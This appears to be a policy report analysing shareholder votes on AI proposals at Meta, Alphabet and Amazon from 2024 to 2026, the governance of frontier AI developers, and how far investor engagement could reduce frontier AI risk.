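In 2024 shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on a proposal about misinformation. The investment firm Arjuna Capital and two campaign groups, Open MIC and Ekō, filed it. It asked the companies to report on the risks of generative AI and measure whether their safeguards worked, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. ISS, one of the two main proxy advisers, recommended voting for it at Meta. The proposal won 17% of all votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, according to Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. A proposal for a committee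 of independent directors to oversee AI at Amazon won 10%.

In 2025 the AFL-CIO's equity index funds asked Amazon for an independent assessment of how its AI affected human rights, according to ICCR, a coalition of more than 300 institutional investors. A former warehouse worker said that algorithms set production quotas at the company and that AI-powered robots created safety risks.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, filed the proposal at Meta on improper use of outside data in AI, which EOS supported and Norges Bank opposed. It filed the same request at Alphabet. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that about 20% of the proposals that went to a vote in 2026 opposed environmental and social policies. The group's request won more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal at the two companies that year, even though its conservative sponsor could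 have put off investors who care about responsible AI.

Of the 2026 requests, the one at Amazon on AI and emissions won the highest share of all votes, 18.4%. A proposal for Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers won the lowest, 0.001%. At Alphabet, a proposal to make the board's audit committee officially responsible for AI won 3.7%.

None of these proposals asked a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists 13 topics that such proposals have covered, from child safety to weapons development, but losing control of an AI system is not one of them.

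### How much of the result founder control explains

Total votes at Alphabet and Meta understate what outside shareholders think, because the founders hold most of the votes. If the insiders all vote against a proposal, and insiders and outsiders vote the same proportion of their shares, then:

independent support = total support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes)

At Meta in 2026, insiders held 60.8% of the votes and everybody else held 39.2%. A proposal for equal voting rights won 26.5% of all votes, or about 68% of independent votes (26.5 ÷ 39.2).

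The table applies the same sum to other proposals from 2026. Amazon's result needs no adjustment, because its founder's shares carry no extra votes.

| Proposal | Company | Share of all votes | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Equal voting rights | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Risks of outside data used in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Risks of outside data used in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
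| AI and emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | 18% |
| AI and emissions targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| AI and emissions targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Audit committee oversight of AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The proposals for equal voting rights failed because of founder control, but the AI proposals would have lost even if the founders had not voted. Excluding the founders' votes also removes most of Amazon's apparent lead in support for the emissions request, since outside shareholders backed it at about the same rate in all three companies.

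These estimates are probably too low. For Meta's misinformation proposal in 2024, the formula gives about 43% if insiders held the same share of votes as in 2026, but Open MIC's *Campaigns* puts independent support at 53.6%. The most likely reason is that founders vote all their shares while many small investors don't vote, so insiders' share of the votes cast is larger than their share of all votes. Raising the 2026 estimate for Meta's data proposal by the same proportion takes it from 26% to about 32%, still well short of half.

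The 2024 vote at Meta is therefore the only clear case here in which founder control defeated an AI proposal that most other shareholders supported. At Alphabet, the same proposal won 45.7% of independent votes, so it would have narrowly failed even without the founders' votes. Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals across the American market in 2025, of which eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five more than 30%.

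Companies could end the guesswork by publishing vote results for each class of share. A proposal asking Meta to do this won nearly half of independent votes in 2026. In June 2026, pension funds and other investors set up a working group to write guidance on such disclosure, according to Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026).

### Why support is low, and why it fell

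Many investors dislike telling a board how to organise itself. Glass Lewis gives this as the main reason for the worst results of 2026, and suggests investors also worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee. The Alphabet proposal was close to the first item on L&G's own list, which asks companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI. But it also specified which committee, a choice that investors who like the principle may reasonably leave to the directors.

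Savers seem to have similar preferences. PensionBee, a British pension provider, surveyed its customers in 2024. Actuarial Post reports that 68% supported the request for a report on generative AI, but only 45% supported the proposed AI committee at Amazon. Both proposals got far less support in the actual votes, so the fund managers who voted on savers' behalf were much more cautious than these savers.

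Proposals that asked only for a report also lost heavily, so prescriptive drafting cannot fully explain the defeats. Some investors may have been content with what companies already published. Norges Bank gave this reason for opposing several AI proposals, and Georgeson's *2025 Proxy Season Report* (2025) found that many investors were satisfied with how boards were performing. Technology companies disclose more about AI than they did in 2022, but the coalition found that they still reveal little about how they apply their principles, which many of the proposals asked about.

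Political pressure explains the fall in support after 2024 better than deference to boards does, since boards had just as much claim to deference before then. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that support for climate proposals at technology companies has declined amid disappointing results and an American backlash against responsible investment. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest asset managers, have pulled back. The *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that in 2025 the largest investors were also reluctant to tell companies what they thought.

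A few managers of that size can change a result by themselves. If three of them hold a fifth of a company's independent votes and switch from supporting a proposal to opposing it, independent support drops by 20 percentage points, even if nobody else changes their vote. This could account for much of the fall in support for AI proposals, but only if those three had previously supported them.

Investors retreated mainly on environmental and social questions, which are the subject of most AI proposals. They were still willing to oppose boards on other issues, and about two-thirds of independent votes at Alphabet and Meta went to equal voting rights in 2026. Mishra found that average support for AI proposals across American companies fell along with support for other environmental and social proposals, but less sharply, apart from the few AI proposals on the environment.

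The averages also exaggerate the most recent decline, because they cover different proposals each year. Where shareholders voted on the same request in 2025 and 2026, support hardly moved, going from 20.1% to 18.4% for Amazon's emissions proposal, from 9.9% to 10.2% for Meta's data proposal, and from 12.4% to 12.3% for Alphabet's. New proposals that few investors supported probably account for most of the drop in 2026. More of the fall between 2024 and 2025 reflected a real loss of support. The vote for an independent assessment of how Alphabet's advertising affects human rights fell from 19% to 14.29%.

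### When companies act without losing a vote

A company may agree to shareholders' demands long before a proposal wins a majority. After a group of shareholders complained that government agencies were using Microsoft's products to abuse human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, Microsoft agreed to an independent assessment by the law firm Foley Hoag and published the findings and recommendations. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, no other platform company has released such detailed findings. However, this does not show that Microsoft then changed how it sold its products.

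Companies also negotiate with campaigners whose proposals have no chance of passing. Cooley's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025) noted that more opponents of environmental and social policies were withdrawing their proposals, possibly because companies were making deals to keep sensitive subjects off the ballot. Shareholders of any political view can use companies' fear of publicity, so even an AI proposal with 10% support gives its filer some leverage.

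The threat of a shareholder proposal works less well on a company that is used to receiving them. For several years, Amazon has received more than almost any other company. ICCR says Amazon remains reluctant to talk to the investors who file them and opposes every environmental, social and governance proposal on its ballot.

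## Can shareholder engagement reduce frontier AI risk?

At the start of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, so L&G had no vote at any of them. Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company, Alphabet. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, and in xAI through its parent, SpaceX, but neither listing enabled them to outvote the founders.

### Who controls the frontier developers

| Developer | Who controls it | How a public investor can own part of it | What that investor can do |
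|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | Indirectly, mainly through Microsoft | Vote and file proposals at Microsoft, but not at OpenAI |
| **Anthropic** | Its founders, with 50.1% of most votes, and a trust that picks four of the seven directors | Directly since November 2026; indirectly through Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | Vote, but public shares never carry more than 49.9% of the total |
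| **xAI** | Elon Musk, with more than 80% of SpaceX's votes | Through SpaceX since June 2026 | Vote at SpaceX, where filing a proposal is unusually hard |
| **Google DeepMind** | Alphabet, whose founders hold just over half the votes | Through Alphabet | Vote and file proposals at Alphabet |

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI's foundation held 26%, but it alone chooses the directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Microsoft's shareholders can ask their own board how it uses its influence over OpenAI, but they cannot vote on who runs it. In June 2026 OpenAI was leaning towards a stock market listing in 2027, Quartz (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff there might be "good reasons to be a private company" while the technology was changing so fast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO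 slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after investors bought $93.5 billion of its shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly control a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Buyers' votes would count if most of the founders could not agree, because the special share would then follow the split among public shareholders. Federal rules also require investors to own shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so those who bought at the listing must wait until November 2027.

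Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that normally have no votes. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of these shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies when it listed. A fund that holds Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft therefore indirectly owns part of Anthropic through all three, but has no say in it. Amazon and Google have commercial influence because they supply Anthropic with computing power. Their shareholders could ask what safety conditions, if any, the two companies attach to their supply contracts.

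SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on 12 June, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Three days before the listing, American pension funds and other investors set out their objections in the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Under the planned bylaws, an investor filing a proposal would have to hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk’s control and curbs shareholder rights* gives an alternative threshold of $1 million in stock, which any large fund could meet. Shareholders would also give up the right to sue as a group. Bruce Herbert, a Seattle investor, told Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters that this closes off voting,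 lawsuits and proposals at the same time.

Investors have the most influence over such terms before a listing, when they can still refuse to buy. But refusing can be expensive. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points.

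Weak shareholder rights are not always bad for safety. Anthropic created its trust to protect its mission from commercial pressure, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Neither safeguard is certain to work. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's management to defer to the board on releases. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

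Investors could also use greater power to speed a developer up. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. Even so, investors had helped reverse a board's decision within days and without a vote, which no investor has done to make a developer more cautious.

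This complicates L&G's policy of opposing directors at American companies with unequal voting rights. At Anthropic, that policy would favour moving power from the founders and the trust to outside shareholders. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted down AI proposals by wide margins in 2026. L&G made an exception for Mastercard when the facts justified one, and it would have to decide whether a safety trust deserves one too.

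### What investors have asked for

Shareholders in the United States and Canada filed about 55 AI proposals in 2024 and 2025, including 14 on human rights, the most common subject (Makinde and Lee, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower count, which rose from 12 in 2024 to 20 in 2026, when the subjects included military uses of AI.

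None of the requests in the table below concerns dangerous capabilities, limits on release or outside tests for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The last column gives examples of questions investors could ask about frontier risk in much the same form.

| Subject | What investors asked for | A similar request about frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rights** | An assessment of how Alphabet's AI-driven advertising affects human rights | An outside assessment of whether the company's models are misaligned |
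| **Misinformation** | A yearly report on the risks of generative AI and whether safeguards work | A yearly report on tests for dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards work |
| **Oversight** | An account of the board's role and the company's ethical guidelines | An account of who can stop a release, and which test results would make them do so |
| **Data** | An assessment of the risks of using outside data improperly | An assessment of the risk that someone steals a model |
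| **Emissions** | An explanation of how the company will meet its climate targets as it builds data centres | An explanation of how it will keep its safety commitments as it releases models faster |
| **Jobs** | A report on how automation will affect workers | A report on how much AI research the company leaves to AI, and how staff check it |

Most shareholder proposals on AI ask for more public disclosure. That may not be enough for frontier risk, because a developer can have good reason to keep some evidence confidential, such as the details of a weakness in its safeguards. Investors would do better to ask the company to show that evidence to a qualified outsider, who would then publish a conclusion. Microsoft agreed to a similar arrangement on human rights when it hired the law firm Foley Hoag. Investors may already make such requests in private. They could also argue that a board needs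 clear responsibility for AI before it can handle any of these risks.

### Whether investors want restraint

Investors are funding the AI build-out that campaigners want them to restrain. They bought Anthropic's shares even though, Lichtenberg reports, its listing documents warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A universal owner could have a financial reason to slow a developer down, because it also owns shares in the companies that the developer's AI might harm. Suppose that releasing a model early would add £50 billion to the developer's value but carry a 1% chance of wiping £20 trillion off the rest of the market. The expected loss is £200 billion, four times the gain, so an investor that owns the same share of every company should object. But if the early release would also add £300 billion to the value of other companies, the same investor should support it. Whether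 universal owners favour restraint therefore depends on how dangerous and how useful they expect AI to be.

Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar at Harvard, doubts that this kind of reasoning will lead fund managers to protect society. His paper *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) examines the theory that managers with diversified funds will make companies cut carbon emissions to protect the rest of their portfolios. He argues that these investors bear only part of the damage from emissions, since much of it falls on people and countries with little weight in stock markets. They also have little influence over unlisted companies.

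Tallarita adds that a manager owes a duty to each of its funds separately. If L&G persuaded Alphabet to give up profit for the sake of the wider economy, clients in a technology fund would lose money so that clients in other funds could gain. This is a serious problem for a manager with many funds, but less of one for Norges Bank, which manages one broad portfolio for one owner.

Frontier AI risk makes Tallarita's first point stronger. An investor can lose no more than its portfolio is worth, however many people a disaster kills. Even a perfect universal owner that considered only returns would therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

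Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers spend too little on stewardship because they keep very little of the gains it produces. Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company for its clients and charges them 0.1% a year. If its stewardship adds £1 billion to the company's value, the clients gain £10 million and the manager gains £10,000 a year in fees. Rival funds that own shares in the same company benefit without paying anything. Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that managers avoid confronting companies because they want those companies' business, such as running their staff pension schemes.

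These criticisms apply to large investors in general, not to L&G's AI work in particular. L&G has opposed boards far more readily than this theory would predict, perhaps because doing so wins it clients. It can also spread the cost by applying one set of AI expectations to thousands of companies. But work on frontier risk requires expensive technical expertise, and L&G's 26-person team must also cover every other subject.

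Universal owners have one real advantage because they own shares in competing companies. A developer may refuse to delay a model because a rival would release one first, but an investor that owns both can ask both to wait. Such a request could bring legal trouble in the United States. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal producers to reduce output. A joint request for AI companies to slow down could attract a similar claim, but asking each company to have its models tested would be much safer legally.

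### How American rules have changed

In February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it riskier for the largest investors to press company boards. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company can report its stake on a short form, Schedule 13G, if it is not trying to influence control of the company. Otherwise it must file the longer Schedule 13D, where it must disclose its plans. Under the staff's new interpretation, an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it tells a company that it will vote against directors unless the company follows its recommendation.

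Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors changed how they engage as a result. In August 2026, Amy Browne of the British fund manager CCLA described stewardship as "less vocal, more cautious and less ambitious overall", according to Investment Week's *CCLA’s Amy Browne on getting creative with stewardship amid the backlash* (2026).

L&G's warning that it may escalate against companies that miss its AI expectations resembles the pressure the SEC staff described. However, L&G was Apple's tenth-largest shareholder in 2024 and probably owns well below 5% of companies that size. The change matters more for BlackRock and Vanguard, whose votes L&G would need to win a majority. They can still meet with companies and vote as they like, but they can no longer safely tell a board that their votes depend on how those meetings go.

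The SEC also changed how it handles shareholder proposals. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask SEC staff to agree that they had legal grounds. On 17 November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering nearly all such requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. Companies still had to give notice, but they could decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, at the risk of a lawsuit.

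Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals in 2025. According to Glass Lewis, SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four reached a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, whereas about two would have at the 2025 rate. This is a small sample from an unusually combative company, and Glass Lewis does not report how many of the seven concerned AI.

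Across the market, companies do not seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate, partly because they feared lawsuits. Zepralka and colleagues found that shareholders had voted on about 90% of AI proposals since 2024. But the total number of proposals on all subjects fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, which may mean some shareholders stopped trying.

Further changes could do much more damage. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot. He has also suggested that some non-binding proposals may be improper under state law. Almost every AI proposal is non-binding, so applying that view broadly could keep them off the ballot. Any new rule is unlikely to take effect before the 2027 proxy season.

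### What research on engagement has found

Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li carried out one of the best-known studies of whether engagement works, *Active Ownership* (2015). A large asset manager gave them its private records of 2,152 attempts to influence 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The researchers checked which attempts had met the manager's goals and compared the companies' share returns with those of similar companies.

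The manager succeeded 18% of the time. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares beat the comparison group by 2.3% on average. They beat it by 7.1% where the engagement succeeded and did no better where it failed. Success was more likely at companies that cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change. On environmental and social subjects, it was also more likely when investors worked together.

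Some of these findings are encouraging for investors in AI. Microsoft and Alphabet have well-known brands and plenty of money, so they resemble the companies that were most likely to agree. The results on working together also suggest that L&G would gain from joining the Collective Impact Coalition.

But the share returns suggest that the successful requests were mostly good for the companies too, or at least did not cost them much, whereas delaying a profitable model could cost a developer a lot. The manager also chose which companies to engage, as Norges Bank did in its test on net-zero targets, so the results may overstate the effect of engagement. And a typical successful engagement took about a year, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The study supports asking developers for better oversight or an outside review, but it is poor evidence that investors could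 persuade a developer to hold back a model.

### What limited pressure can still achieve

Defenders of engagement argue that disclosure is useful even when no shareholder can act on it, because it creates a record for regulators and courts. SOC Investment Group, an American shareholder group, has already complained to the SEC that SpaceX's listing documents did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the takeover, Bloomberg Government reports. Nobody outside could have made that complaint while xAI was private. OpenAI still publishes much less. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to make so little public.

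Votes against directors can also matter when they fall short of a majority. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (2019), by Reena Aggarwal, Sandeep Dahiya and Nagpurnanand Prabhala, found that directors who faced more opposition in uncontested elections were more likely to leave the board, and that those who stayed tended to move to less prominent positions. These directors may already have been performing badly, so the votes may not have caused every departure.

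Threatening to vote against directors is most promising at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds a majority of votes and directors have reason to care what large investors think. It is weakest at Anthropic, whose directors owe their seats to the founders or the trust, and at SpaceX, whose directors owe theirs to Musk. At Microsoft and Amazon, L&G could announce that it will vote against the director responsible for AI unless the company has its most capable models independently tested. L&G could do this without filing a proposal or waiting for the SEC.

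Investors can also lobby for laws, which apply to private companies and to founders who ignore their shareholders. For example, a California law was due to start requiring companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in November 2026 if they do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue, whether or not they are listed. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not published their emissions, and many investors had stopped pressing companies on climate, according to *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026).

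A law requiring independent tests of frontier models would apply to OpenAI and xAI as well as the companies where L&G has a meaningful vote. Developers would also have much less reason to fear that a less careful rival covered by the law would overtake them. Investors would be useful allies in passing such a law, because legislators could not easily dismiss them as hostile to an industry they invest in. Yet L&G did not sign the 2023 investor statement supporting the EU's AI Act.
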